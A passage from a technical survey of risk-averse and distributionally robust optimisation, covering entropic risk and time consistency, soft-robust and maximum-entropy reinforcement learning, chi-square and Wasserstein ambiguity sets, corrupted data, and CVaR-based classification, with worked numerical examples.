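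This helps with errors that persist for a whole run. Suppose each of 100 steps fails with probability 0.01, and the loss is the number of failures. At $\theta = 2.4$, the worst-case failure rate is 0.1 and the entropic risk is 4.0. The bound on the expected number of failures is 4.1 if the true rate is 0.02, 10 if it is 0.1, and 21.9 if it is 0.2. The bound also holds when the loss is 1 if at least five steps fail and 0 otherwise. Static CVaR was too low for this loss when the failure rate doubled to 0.02. At that rate, the bound with $\theta = 4$ is 0.14, and the true expected loss is 0.051.

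Discounting complicates matters because entropic risk is not positively homogeneous. Hau and colleagues use the identity $\rho_\theta(\gamma X) = \gamma\rho_{\gamma\theta}(X)$ to show that the risk aversion at step $t$ has to be $\theta\gamma^t$:

$$v_t(s) = \min_a \ \rho_{\theta\gamma^t}\big(c(s,a)+\gamma v_{t+1}(s')\big).$$

At least one optimal policy is deterministic and depends only on the state and the time. It becomes less cautious as the run goes on. At $\gamma = 0.95$, the risk aversion halves about every 13.5 steps. This happens because the adversary incurs the same relative-entropy penalty for a late deviation as for an early one, but the damage from a late deviation is discounted, so the adversary concentrates on the start of the run. This objective with a low discount factor is therefore a poor choice for a designer who fears late accidents as much as early ones.

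Minimising the EVaR of the total cost requires no new algorithm. For each $\theta$, one solves the entropic problem above, adds $\log(1/\alpha)/\theta$, and keeps the lowest result. The objective is minimised over both the policy and $\theta$, so exchanging the order of the two minimisations does not change the result, unlike the exchange that made the CVaR decomposition fail.

### Why time consistency leads to entropic risk

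Kupper and Schachermayer (2009), in *Representation Results for Law Invariant Time Consistent Functions*, gave exact conditions under which entropic risk is the only measure with this behaviour. They consider a family of risk measures $\rho_0, \rho_1, \dots$, where $\rho_t$ evaluates a bounded loss using the information available at time $t$. Each $\rho_t$ is monotone, gives a loss of zero a risk of zero, and rises by $m$ when one adds an amount $m$ already known at time $t$. The theorem needs three further conditions:

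- law invariance: $\rho_0(X)$ depends only on the probability distribution of $X$;
- time consistency: $\rho_0(X) = \rho_0(\rho_t(X))$ for every $t$;
- relevance: a positive loss on any event of positive probability, and zero elsewhere, has positive risk.

Under these conditions, $\rho_t$ must be the entropic risk given the information at time $t$, for a single fixed $\theta$. This $\theta$ can be positive, negative, zero (which gives the mean) or infinite (which gives the maximum). Additionally assuming convexity rules out negative $\theta$, which describes a risk-seeking agent, and makes the relevance condition redundant.

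The proof builds every loss out of small coin flips:

1. Take a fair flip that adds or subtracts $\varepsilon$. Its risk under $\rho_0$ matches its entropic risk for some value of $\theta$.
2. Add up many such flips, subtracting the risk of one flip at each step. By time consistency and law invariance, this random walk has the same risk at the end as at the start, even if one stops it early by a rule that depends on its path.
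3. With small enough flips, a suitable stopping rule gives the walk almost the same distribution as any chosen bounded loss. Law invariance then forces that loss to have almost the same risk as the stopped walk, which is its entropic risk.

The setting has infinitely many periods, each with new randomness. Law invariance is the condition a designer is most likely to give up. *Adapted Law Invariance and Time-Consistent Dynamic Risk Measures* (2026) points out that the usual condition makes risk depend only on the final distribution of the loss. If risk may also depend on how information about the loss arrives, coherent measures other than the mean and the maximum become possible again. Nested CVaR is an example, but a designer who keeps it must accept that it depends on when losses become known.

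### Soft-robust Markov decision processes

Instead of evaluating the total discounted cost, a designer can use the same $\theta$ at every step. Zhang, Hu and Li (2023), in *Soft Robust MDPs and Risk-Sensitive MDPs*, study recursions of the form

$$v(s) = \min_a\big\{c(s,a)+\gamma\,\rho\big(v(s')\big)\big\},$$

where $\rho$ can be any convex risk measure. They show that $v$ is also the value of a soft-robust MDP, in which the adversary may choose any transition model $\hat P_t$ at each step and pays a penalty $D$:

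$$v(s_0) = \min_\pi\sup_{\{\hat P_t\}} E\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t\big(c(s_t,a_t)-\gamma D(\hat P_t,P)\big)\Big].$$

For entropic risk, the penalty $D$ is $\mathrm{KL}(\hat P_t\|P)/\theta$. If $D$ is instead zero inside some set of transition models and infinite outside it, the problem is an ordinary robust MDP. The equality holds for the best policy and for every fixed stationary policy. A deterministic stationary policy is optimal, and a single fixed transition model is the worst case for it.

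Here the penalty is discounted along with the cost, so the agent stays equally cautious throughout. If the relative entropy of the true model is at most $\kappa$ at every state and action, the expected total cost at deployment exceeds the policy's risk-adjusted value by at most $\gamma\kappa/(\theta(1-\gamma))$. For example, doubling a failure probability from 0.01 to 0.02 gives $\kappa \approx 0.004$, which adds about 0.07 to the bound when $\gamma = 0.95$ and $\theta = 1$.

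Zhang and colleagues average over the policy's random actions outside the risk measure, so the penalty is the same for every policy. In the older definition, which they trace to Ruszczyński's Markov risk measures, the corresponding uncertainty set generally depends on the policy. They also prove that, with this change, exact policy-gradient descent reaches the global optimum when the policy stores a separate probability for each state and action. This convergence can fail under the older definition.

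### Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning

Many reinforcement-learning systems already contain an entropy term, but mainly to encourage exploration. These maximum-entropy methods reward the policy for choosing its actions at random by minimising the expected total loss minus the entropy of the actions, $H(\pi) = -\sum_a\pi(a)\log\pi(a)$. The entropy is often multiplied by a coefficient. Eysenbach and Levine (2021), in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, asked whether this entropy term alone makes a policy robust.

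For errors in the loss function it does, in a limited sense. Suppose the policy trained on a loss $\ell$ and the true loss is $\tilde\ell$. Applying the Donsker–Varadhan formula to the choice of action in one state gives

$$E_\pi[\tilde\ell] \le E_\pi[\ell]-H(\pi)+\log\sum_a e^{\tilde\ell(a)-\ell(a)}.$$

If two actions have losses of 1 and 2, the maximum-entropy policy chooses the first with probability 0.73. If the losses are then swapped, the bound is 1.81 and the policy's expected loss is 1.73, while a policy that always chose the first action would lose 2.

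The set in Eysenbach and Levine's first theorem contains the loss functions for which the last term, summed over the run and averaged over the policy's states, is at most $\varepsilon$. The highest expected loss over this set is the maximum-entropy objective plus $\varepsilon$, because the adversary can raise every loss equally until this quantity reaches $\varepsilon$. The theorem instead states that the highest expected loss equals the objective itself for some positive $\varepsilon$. The two are equal only when $\varepsilon = 0$, and with a single state and finitely many actions, the set for $\varepsilon = 0$ contains only losses lower than the ones in training. The best policy is the same for every fixed $\varepsilon$, so the error affects the guaranteed bound on the loss but not the training method.

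The second theorem concerns the transition model. It requires every loss to be negative, so let $g = -\ell$ be the gain. For a run of $T$ steps, the designer trains on a pessimistic loss,

$$\bar\ell(s,a) = -\frac{1}{T}\log g(s,a)-H(s'\mid s,a),$$

whose last term is the entropy of the next state. The set contains every transition model $\tilde p$ for which

$$D(\tilde p) = E_{\pi,p}\Big[\sum_t\log\sum_{a',s'}\frac{p(s'\mid s_t,a')}{\tilde p(s'\mid s_t,a')}\Big] \le \varepsilon,$$

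with integrals in place of the inner sum for continuous problems. Let $\bar J$ be the expected total pessimistic loss minus the entropy of the actions. The theorem claims that, for every model in the set, the expected total gain plus the action entropy is at least $Te^{-\bar J}$.

This fails in a very small case. Let a run have one step, with two actions, two equally likely next states whatever the action, and a gain that is always 1. The policy chooses its action by a coin flip. Its gain plus entropy is 1.69, but the claimed lower bound is 4, even though the nominal model belongs to the set at the $\varepsilon$ that the paper's own formula gives. The proof turns the limit on $D$ into a penalty and then loses track of the penalty's size. Keeping it gives a valid bound,

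$$E_{\tilde p}\Big[\sum_t\ell(s_t,a_t)\Big] \le -Te^{-\bar J-D(\tilde p)},$$

so the guaranteed gain shrinks exponentially as $D$ grows. In the small case the guaranteed gain is 1, which is correct.

The ratio in $D$ is inverted relative to the weights in a risk envelope. New transitions are allowed because the gain is never negative, so the least a new outcome can add is zero. Removing a transition that was possible in training carries an infinite penalty. Eysenbach and Levine also calculate that, in a linear system with normally distributed noise, the penalty is infinite if the adversary shifts the next state but keeps the variance unchanged. The set therefore excludes a small constant push, which carries only a small penalty under entropic risk.

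The experiments were more encouraging than the theorem. In one task, a simulated robot arm pushed a puck to a goal, and the test added an obstacle absent from training. The maximum-entropy policy often went around the obstacle, while the policy from standard training almost always hit it. In another task, the robot inserted a peg into a hole, and an optimiser searched for the worst position of the hole. Both policies succeeded nearly every time when the hole moved slightly. At shifts of 1.5 and 2 cm, only the maximum-entropy policy worked, and beyond that neither did. When the masses of simulated robots changed, maximum-entropy training with a large coefficient did at least about as well as two methods designed for robustness.

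These results probably come from the variety of behaviour the policy learns, since a policy that has learned several routes can use another when one is blocked. The theorem doesn't explain the obstacle result, because it doesn't cover changes that remove transitions, as a solid obstacle does, and it requires noisy dynamics, while the physics simulator is deterministic. The robots in these tests also trained on their ordinary loss instead of the pessimistic one. A further test used the worst loss function in the first theorem's set, and only maximum-entropy training did well. But the expected value of that loss is the maximum-entropy objective itself, so the test mostly confirms that the training worked.

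The entropy coefficient also has to be chosen carefully. When the puck was knocked sideways during a run, only the policy with the largest coefficient handled the larger shifts. Yet an appendix shows that, for a fixed training loss, raising the coefficient shrinks the set of loss functions the guarantee covers. Eysenbach and Levine acknowledge that the pessimistic loss is hard to compute when the noise varies between states, and that maximum-entropy training may not be robust over the more common relative-entropy and $H_\infty$ sets.

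A designer who knows which loss functions are possible can do better by choosing the training loss to fit them. On ten small problems, each with five actions and five possible reward functions, Eysenbach and Levine searched for a training reward whose robust set contained all five reward functions. The resulting policies averaged 91 per cent of the best possible worst-case reward, compared with 60 per cent for choosing actions uniformly at random and 56 per cent for training on the lowest of the five rewards for each action.

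## Guarantees from a finite sample

The guarantees so far apply to a nominal distribution that the designer knows exactly or can sample as often as necessary. Someone who trains a diagnostic model on 1,000 patient records has only those records. The average loss on them differs by chance from the average over all patients, and choosing the model with the lowest sample average adds to the error. Suppose ten models all have a true mean loss of 5, and the loss on a single record has a standard deviation of 10. Each model's sample mean then has a standard error of 0.32, and if the errors are independent, the lowest of the ten sample means is about 4.5 on average. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues, 2019) describes this bias, known as the optimizer's curse, as one reason to put an ambiguity set around the sample.

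A second reason is that deployment may differ from the situation that produced the sample. *Robust Processing and Learning* (Wang, Dai and colleagues, 2026) lists scarce data, where the sample is small but unbiased, and distribution shift, where the environment changes, as separate sources of uncertainty. The two problems need ambiguity sets of very different sizes.

### The chi-square ball

Let $z_1, \dots, z_n$ be the losses of one decision on $n$ samples, with mean $\bar z$ and standard deviation $s$. An adversary gives sample $i$ the probability $q_i/n$, where the weights $q_i$ are non-negative and average 1. The chi-square ball of radius $r$ contains all such weights with

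$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n (q_i - 1)^2 \le r.$$

Duchi and Namkoong (2016), in *Variance-based regularization with convex objectives*, derive the worst case in a few steps:

1. Since $q_i - 1$ averages zero, the adversary raises the expected loss by $\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (q_i-1)(z_i - \bar z)$.
2. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this is at most $\sqrt{r}\,s$.
3. The weights $q_i = 1 + \sqrt{r}\,(z_i - \bar z)/s$ reach this limit, provided that none of them is negative.

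The worst-case expected loss is therefore exactly $\bar z + \sqrt{r}\,s$ if the lowest loss is no more than $s/\sqrt{r}$ below the mean. Policy A from the five-model example has a mean loss of 5.6 and a standard deviation of 4.96. At $r = 0.25$ the condition holds, and the worst case is 8.1, with probabilities of 0.09, 0.13, 0.17, 0.25 and 0.37 on the five models. At $r = 4$ the condition fails. The adversary can put all the probability on model 5, which gives a loss of 14. The formula gives 15.5, which is more than policy A can lose.

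The formula is always an upper bound, and Duchi and Namkoong show that it exceeds the worst case by at most $r$ times the range of the losses. In training, however, its penalty on the standard deviation generally makes the objective non-convex, even when the loss is convex, and can rank a chance of gain with no risk of loss below a guaranteed zero. The worst case over the ball is a coherent risk measure and is convex in the decision whenever the loss is. In their 2024 survey, Kuhn and colleagues note that most smooth divergences behave like chi-square near the nominal distribution, so the choice between them matters little when the radius is small.

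### A radius for sampling error

Duchi, Glynn and Namkoong (2016), in *Statistics of Robust Optimization*, set the radius to $r = \rho/n$, so it shrinks as the sample grows, and the worst case adds about $\sqrt{\rho/n}\,s$ to the mean. They take $\rho$ from the chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom. Its 90th percentile, 2.71, gives an upper bound whose confidence approaches 95 per cent as $n$ grows. For 1,000 records with a mean loss of 5 and a standard deviation of 10, the bound is 5.52. An ordinary one-sided 95 per cent confidence limit gives the same number, because its multiplier is 1.645, which is about $\sqrt{2.71}$.

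When the learner also minimises this worst case over decisions, the minimum is an upper confidence bound on the lowest expected loss that any decision can achieve. It does not automatically bound the expected loss of the chosen decision, which may be higher. *The Empirical Likelihood Approach to Quantifying Uncertainty in Sample Average Approximation* (2016) uses a related pair of worst-case problems to build confidence intervals for the difference between these two expected losses.

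For a bound on the chosen decision, Duchi and Namkoong require the inequality to hold for all decisions at once. With a linear model of $d$ parameters and bounded losses, $\rho$ must then grow in proportion to $d \log n$, and the bound needs an extra term of order $\rho/n$. The bound is useful for a model with few parameters and many samples, but not for one with more parameters than samples. The robust method can also learn faster than ordinary training. In an example that Duchi and Namkoong construct and call somewhat contrived, its excess loss shrinks roughly like $(\log n)/n$, compared with $1/\sqrt{n}$ for minimising the average.

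These bounds hold even though the ball usually doesn't contain the true distribution. Every distribution in the ball puts all its probability on the $n$ samples, whereas a continuous distribution gives each of those points probability zero. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn (2015), in *Data-Driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric*, make this objection to relative-entropy balls, and it applies here too. The confidence bound still holds because it only requires some reweighting of the sample in the ball to have a mean loss at least as high as the true one.

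The same bounds offer almost no protection against a change of environment. Suppose 5 per cent of the 1,000 records come from patients over 80. At $r = 0.0027$, the adversary can raise their share to about 6.1 per cent. With 100,000 records, the radius is smaller and the adversary can raise the share only to 5.1 per cent. This is appropriate for sampling error, because a larger sample gives a more precise estimate of the share. But if the hospital opens a clinic in a retirement town and the share rises to 20 per cent, the learner needs a radius of about 0.47, however many records it has. Duchi and Namkoong (2018), in *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, therefore keep the radius fixed as the sample grows.

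### Subpopulations of a minimum size

A fixed radius is easier to choose if it has a concrete meaning, and CVaR provides one. The average loss of any group that makes up a share $\beta$ of the population is at most the average loss over the worst fraction $\beta$ of outcomes. If $\beta \ge \alpha$, this is at most the CVaR at level $\alpha$. So CVaR at $\alpha = 0.05$ bounds the mean loss of every group that makes up at least 5 per cent of the population. The learner doesn't need group labels or even a list of the groups, which is useful when, for example, nobody recorded the accents in a speech dataset.

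In the 2018 paper, Duchi and Namkoong show that the risk envelope contains exactly the distributions of such groups, if membership can depend on unobserved factors and chance. They also analyse how the objective behaves on a mixed population. Suppose 90 per cent of measurements come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and the rest from one with mean 10, both with variance 1, and the learner must choose one number $x$ with loss $\frac{1}{2}(x - y)^2$ for a measurement $y$. At $\alpha = 1$ the best choice is the overall mean, 1, which has an expected loss of 1 for the majority and 41 for the minority. As $\alpha$ goes to zero, the best choice approaches 5, which has an expected loss of 13 for both. Finding this compromise requires no group labels, but the average loss rises from 5 to 13.

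The guarantee can be very loose because it also covers groups that no one would normally define. Suppose a model misdiagnoses 10 per cent of patients in every clinic because the disease is partly unpredictable. If the loss is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, its CVaR at $\alpha = 0.05$ is 1. The worst 5 per cent of patients are all misdiagnosed, and the bound allows for a clinic made up entirely of such patients. Duchi and Namkoong acknowledge that their approach is more conservative than methods that assume only the inputs change, because it also allows the relation between inputs and outcomes to change.

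A chi-square ball can cover the same groups. A group that makes up a share $\beta$ of the population is at chi-square distance $1/\beta - 1$ from the whole, so covering every group of at least 5 per cent requires a radius of 19. This is about 7,000 times the radius that covered sampling error in 1,000 records.

### The price in data

With 1,000 samples and $\alpha = 0.05$, the estimated CVaR is the average of just fifty losses. Let $e$ be the mean excess of these losses over the threshold and $s_{\text{tail}}$ their standard deviation. For large samples, the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula gives a standard error of about

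$$\sqrt{\frac{s_{\text{tail}}^2 + (1-\alpha)e^2}{\alpha n}}.$$

If the loss is exponentially distributed with mean 1, the true CVaR is 4.0. With 1,000 samples, the standard error is 0.20 for the CVaR estimate and 0.03 for the mean. Estimating the CVaR with the precision that 1,000 samples give for the mean would take about 39,000 samples.

The estimate is also too low on average, because the threshold $b$ that minimises the formula on the sample partly fits noise in that sample. At $\alpha = 0.05$ this bias is negligible, about 0.01. At $\alpha = 0.001$ the estimate is the largest loss in the sample, which averages 7.5 when the true CVaR is 7.9. The estimate is the same for any smaller $\alpha$, so at $\alpha = 10^{-6}$ it still averages about 7.5, while the true CVaR is 14.8. A designer who sets $\alpha$ below 0.001 to cover rarer disasters therefore gets no extra coverage from the same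 data.

Both problems get worse if the learner chose its model using the same sample. Evaluating the finished model on 1,000 fresh records avoids this. If the estimated CVaR is then 4.0 with a standard error of 0.20, the approximate 95 per cent upper limit on the CVaR is 4.3. So 4.3 is also an upper limit, at the same confidence, on the mean loss of every group that makes up at least 5 per cent of the population.

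Other ambiguity sets of fixed size can need much more data. In the 2018 paper, Duchi and Namkoong study a family of divergences in which the adversary's penalty for a weight $q$ grows like $q^k$. For $k > 1$, the worst-case expected loss is

$$\min_b \Big\{ b + c\,\big(E[\max(X-b,0)^{k_*}]\big)^{1/k_*}\Big\}, \qquad k_* = \frac{k}{k-1},$$

where $c = (1 + k(k-1)\rho)^{1/k}$ and $\rho$ is the limit on the average penalty. The chi-square ball has $k = 2$, and CVaR is the limit as $k$ goes to infinity. A smaller $k$ lets the adversary increase rare outcomes more. For bounded losses, Duchi and Namkoong prove that the error in the worst-case loss shrinks at the rates in the table, and that no method can do better by more than logarithmic factors. The last column shows, for $\rho = 1$, how probable the adversary can make an event with a nominal probability of 0.001.

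| $k$ | Error shrinks like | Data needed to halve the error | Worst-case probability of the rare event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $n^{-1/2}$ | 4 times as much | 0.05 |
| 1.5 | $n^{-1/3}$ | 8 times as much | 0.09 |
| 1.2 | $n^{-1/6}$ | 64 times as much | 0.15 |

The last column explains the rates. A sample of 1,000 contains no instance of this event with probability 0.37. When that happens, an estimate of the mean leaves out only 0.001 times the loss, but at $k = 1.2$ an estimate of the worst case leaves out about 0.15 times the loss.

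The theorem covers only finite values of $k$, but the standard error above shows that CVaR's error also shrinks like $n^{-1/2}$, with an extra factor of roughly $1/\sqrt{\alpha}$. CVaR is also easier to train on small random batches than a chi-square ball of fixed radius. *Large-Scale Methods for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2020) shows that the variance of CVaR's gradient estimate is inversely proportional to the batch size, with a factor of $1/\alpha$. The chi-square ball has no such general bound, because for any batch size there is some problem on which the variance remains large.

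### Wasserstein balls

None of these sets can include an outcome that is missing from the sample. Wasserstein balls can, because they measure how far probability has to move. The Wasserstein distance between two distributions $P'$ and $P$ is

$$W(P',P) = \min_{\text{joint distributions}} E\big[\lVert Z' - Z\rVert\big],$$

where $Z'$ has distribution $P'$, $Z$ has distribution $P$, and the minimum is over all ways of pairing them. If $P$ is a pile of earth and $P'$ is the shape one wants, $W$ is the least total work, counted as mass times distance. The ambiguity set is a ball of radius $\varepsilon$ around the sample, so the adversary may move all the probability by $\varepsilon$, or 1 per cent of it by $100\varepsilon$.

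This set can cover a single robot from a continuous range, which CVaR could not do at any positive $\alpha$. If torso masses follow the distribution from the hopper experiment, centred on 6, a deployment with a mass of exactly 8.5 is at a distance of about 2.5 from it. However, the designer has to choose how to measure distance, and the choice matters when the data combine masses, temperatures and friction coefficients.

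Suppose the loss changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance. Moving probability by $\varepsilon$ on average then raises the expected loss by at most $\varepsilon L$, so

$$\sup_{W(P',\hat P_n)\le\varepsilon} E_{P'}[\ell(Z)] \le \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \ell(Z_i) + \varepsilon L,$$

where $\hat P_n$ gives each sample probability $1/n$. For a linear loss $\theta \cdot Z$ with ordinary Euclidean distance, $L$ is the length of the vector $\theta$. Minimising the right-hand side means minimising the average loss plus a penalty on large coefficients. Statisticians already use such penalties, called regularisation, to prevent overfitting.

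Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn note that the two sides are equal when the loss is linear in $Z$, possibly with a constant added, and $Z$ can take any value. The adversary then shifts every sample by $\varepsilon$ in the worst direction. If $Z$ has a limited range, the worst case can be lower than the formula gives. For example, with samples of 0.5 and 0.8, a loss of $2Z$ and $\varepsilon = 0.5$, the formula gives 2.3, but if $Z$ cannot exceed 1, the expected loss cannot exceed 2.

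Other losses can make the objective useless. If the loss is $Z^2$, $Z$ is unbounded and all samples are at zero, the adversary can move a probability of $\varepsilon/D$ to a distance $D$. This uses up the radius $\varepsilon$ and gives an expected loss of $\varepsilon D$, which grows without limit as $D$ does. Jumps in the loss can also cause problems. If a robot incurs a loss of 1 whenever it is past a certain line, and all samples put it exactly on the line, the worst-case expected loss is 1 for every positive radius. Both examples come from Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn, whose version of the second does not involve a robot.

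Their main statistical result is that the ball contains the true distribution with probability at least $1-\delta$ if the radius is

$$\varepsilon = \left(\frac{\log(c_1/\delta)}{c_2\,n}\right)^{1/\max(m,2)}.$$

Here $m$ is the number of dimensions of $Z$, and $c_1$ and $c_2$ are constants that depend on $m$ and the tails of the distribution. The formula requires tails that decay at least exponentially and an $n$ large enough for the radius to be at most 1. It applies in every dimension except 2, which needs a slightly different formula. When the ball contains the true distribution, the worst-case value bounds the expected loss of every decision, including the one the learner chose. The guarantee therefore holds for a finite sample and does not depend on the number of parameters.

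Halving the radius takes 8 times as much data in three dimensions and 1,024 times as much in ten. In the 2019 tutorial, Kuhn and colleagues explain that this growth is unavoidable, because the error in approximating a general continuous distribution by a distribution on $n$ points can't shrink faster than $n^{-1/m}$ in $m$ dimensions. But the learner doesn't need to approximate the whole distribution to bound a mean loss. Duchi and colleagues point out that their chi-square bounds shrink like $n^{-1/2}$ in any dimension.

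Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn advise against using their own formula in practice because it makes decisions too conservative. The formula gives a larger ball than necessary, and the worst-case value can be a valid bound even when the true distribution lies outside the ball. They recommend choosing the radius by cross-validation, which tests each candidate radius on held-out data, or by a similar resampling method. This is sensible, but the held-out data come from the same source as the training data, so the radius again accounts only for sampling error.

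### Corrupted data

Mistakes in a dataset cause the same problem for a worst-case objective as the simulator bug in the five-model example. If 10 of 1,000 records have wrong labels and all 10 have losses among the fifty highest, they carry 1 per cent of the weight in the average loss but 20 per cent in the CVaR at $\alpha = 0.05$. If 50 records have wrong labels, the CVaR may depend only on them.

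One reply is to be optimistic about the data and take the best case over a set of distributions instead of the worst. Antil and colleagues relate this to robust statistics, where a standard method drops the samples with the highest losses before averaging. They also describe several attempts to combine the best-case and worst-case approaches, including one by Jiang and Xie that uses an optimistic version of CVaR to handle outliers and a Wasserstein ball to protect against new data.

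Their own method combines CVaR with Rockafellian relaxation, in which the learner chooses a correction to the data at the same time as the decision. At a correction of zero, the objective is the original one. A simple version for a finite sample shows the idea. Let the learner choose new probabilities $p_i'$ in place of $1/n$, and pay a penalty $\kappa$ for each unit of probability it removes:

$$\min_{x,\,b,\,p'} \ b + \frac{1}{\alpha}\sum_{i=1}^n p_i' \max(\ell_i(x)-b,0) + \kappa\sum_{i=1}^n \max\Big(\frac{1}{n}-p_i',0\Big).$$

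Moving probability from sample $i$ to a sample below the threshold reduces the objective by $(\ell_i(x) - b)/\alpha$ per unit moved but adds a penalty of $\kappa$ per unit. The learner therefore drops every sample whose loss is more than $\alpha\kappa$ above $b$ and keeps the rest of the tail.

Antil and colleagues work mainly on engineering problems governed by partial differential equations. They prove that the solutions of the corrupted problem converge to those of the original problem as the corruption vanishes. They also report that, in their numerical examples, the method can recover the best decision for the original problem despite outliers from corrupted samples.

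The relaxation uses only the size of the loss, so it treats a typing error and a real disaster the same way. If a dropped record describes something that happened, the learner has removed a case that the risk-averse objective was meant to protect against, and the final value no longer bounds the expected loss over the original set. Antil and colleagues think the combined method is mainly useful for showing decision-makers how the best decision changes with the assumed corruption and risk aversion. That seems right, and a designer could use the method to list a few influential records for someone to check by hand.

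### Choosing a radius for a real shift

No formula based on the sample alone can determine how much the environment will change. In the 2018 paper, Duchi and Namkoong call the right choice of divergence and radius an important open question. They offer two heuristics, both of which use differences within the available data as a proxy for future shifts.

The first heuristic sorts the training data by outcome into five equal groups and holds out a fifth of each. The learner trains with several radii and keeps the one with the lowest loss on the worst held-out group. The second heuristic chooses the radius using a small extra dataset from a group known to do worse than average. In a simulated regression with 1,000 training samples, Duchi and Namkoong chose the radius on 100 observations from one such group and tested the model on a more extreme group that never appeared in training. The model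 did well on that group and lost little average performance. The first heuristic was somewhat too conservative in the same test.

They also trained a classifier on handwritten digits mixed with a small share of typed digits, using features from a small neural network. The table gives error rates on typed digits for ordinary training and for the largest chi-square radius they tabulate (100 in the units used here).

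| Share of typed digits in training | Ordinary training | Robust training |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17.4% | 16.8% |
| 0.1% | 12.1% | 10.4% |
| 1% | 6.0% | 5.2% |
| 10% | 2.1% | 0.6% |

The error on handwritten digits rose by at most 0.2 percentage points. A radius of 100 covers groups that make up about 1 per cent or more of the data, so the guarantee applies to the last two rows, although it bounds the training loss, not the error rate. With no typed digits in training, nothing guarantees an improvement, and the error on the typed digit 6 rose from 35.6 to 38.4 per cent. Collecting more typed digits helped more than robust training. Raising their share from 1 to 10 per cent cut the ordinary error by almost 4 percentage points, while robust training at 1 per cent cut it by less than 1.

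A designer with records of earlier deployments can choose the radius more systematically. Suppose a model has run in 19 hospitals that played no part in its training. For each hospital, the designer finds the smallest radius at which the bound would have covered the actual mean loss, and uses the largest of the 19 radii. If the next hospital is like a random draw from the same pool, the chance that it needs a larger radius is at most 1 in 20.

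For this one model, the highest mean loss among the 19 hospitals would give the same assurance without any ambiguity set. The radius is useful mainly for training the next model, which then needs its own check on hospitals the designer did not use to choose the radius. The 1 in 20 figure holds only if the next hospital resembles the earlier ones, so it doesn't apply to the first deployment in a new country or during an epidemic.

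## Tail-loss and worst-group training of neural networks

The subpopulation bound in the previous section shows that a classifier with a low CVaR does well on every group above a certain size. Neural networks trained for this purpose have often failed to show this benefit. The risk measure still equals the worst-case expected loss for these networks, but this applies to the training loss on the training examples, while users care about the error rate on new ones.

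### Tail risk and the error rate

The zero-one loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, so its mean is the error rate $e$. If a classifier gets 4 per cent of cases wrong, its worst 10 per cent of cases include all of these errors, and its CVaR at $\alpha = 0.1$ is 40 per cent. In general,

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha = \min\Big(1, \frac{e}{\alpha}\Big).$$

Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021) point out in *Boosted CVaR Classification* that CVaR ranks deterministic classifiers exactly as the error rate does when their error rates are below $\alpha$. Classifiers with error rates of $\alpha$ or more all have a CVaR of 1.

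Suppose one classifier is wrong about everyone in a minority that makes up 4 per cent of the population and right about everyone else, while another is wrong about 5 per cent of every group. At $\alpha = 0.1$ their CVaRs are 40 and 50 per cent, so minimising CVaR selects the classifier that fails the whole minority. Both CVaRs are correct bounds, because the risk envelope includes every subset that makes up a tenth of the population, however arbitrary.

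Hu, Niu and colleagues had already proved a similar result in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?* (2016) for ambiguity sets based on relative entropy, chi-square distance and related divergences. With only two possible losses, the adversary can only move probability from right answers to wrong ones, by an amount that depends only on the error rate.

Designers train on smoother losses, so robust training can still change the classifier, though not necessarily for the better. Hu and colleagues show that, for a model with a single output, any stationary point of the robust objective is also a stationary point of ordinary training on a steeper loss. The adversary gives more weight to examples with higher loss, and multiplying each example's gradient by its weight has the same effect as using a steeper loss. For example, let $m$ be the margin, which is positive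 for a right answer and negative for a wrong one. If the weights are proportional to $e^{\text{loss}}$, robust training on the logistic loss $\log(1+e^{-m})$ becomes ordinary training on the exponential loss $e^{-m}$. At a margin of $-5$, the logistic loss has a slope of about 1 and the exponential loss has a slope of about 148, so one mislabelled example can have a very large influence.

They address this by making the adversary reweight whole groups, with the same factor for every member. The objective then depends on group error rates, which can take any value between 0 and 1, so it no longer reduces to the overall error. They tested this with linear classifiers on eight datasets, using the classes as groups and relative entropy to limit the change in class proportions. Each cell for the three datasets below gives the ordinary error rate, then the worst-case error rate over the allowed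 class proportions.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | Adversary reweights examples | Adversary reweights classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 15.3%, 30.4% | 15.4%, 30.4% | 18.7%, 19.1% |
| Letter | 14.3%, 36.6% | 15.2%, 34.7% | 19.3%, 22.5% |
| Satimage | 25.2%, 39.5% | 30.8%, 47.9% | 32.2%, 39.6% |

Reweighting classes greatly reduced the worst-case error on the first two datasets but raised the average error somewhat. On the third, it raised the average error without reducing the worst-case error.

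### Choosing a classifier at random

Zhai and colleagues avoid the problem without groups by picking a classifier at random for each prediction. An example's loss is then its probability of a wrong answer. Suppose five classifiers each have an error rate of 10 per cent, and no two of them are wrong on the same example. Choosing among them uniformly at random keeps the error rate at 10 per cent, but no example has an error probability above 0.2, and the CVaR at $\alpha = 0.1$ falls from 1 to 0.2. At equal error rates, randomising cannot increase CVaR, because no loss exceeds 1 and the adversary can multiply the probability of drawing an example by at most $1/\alpha$.

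In this example, however, a majority vote would always be right, so its CVaR would be 0. A vote is deterministic and lowers CVaR by lowering the error rate. Randomising is useful for the errors that voting cannot remove.

Their training method is a form of boosting, which builds a series of classifiers that each concentrate on earlier mistakes:

1. Train a classifier with equal weights on all examples.
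2. Increase the weight of every example that it gets wrong by a fixed factor.
3. Train the next classifier with the new weights, and repeat.
4. On validation data, find the probabilities of choosing each classifier that minimise CVaR.

In tests on one dataset of criminal records and three of images, the random ensemble had a much lower CVaR than a single classifier at small $\alpha$, and nearly the same CVaR at large $\alpha$. Part of the gap at small $\alpha$ is automatic, because a single classifier has a CVaR of 1 whenever its error rate is at least $\alpha$. The ensemble also made more errors on the majority. Zhai and colleagues warn that people can exploit a randomised classifier by using it repeatedly, for example by resubmitting a credit card application until it is approved.

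### Networks that fit every training example

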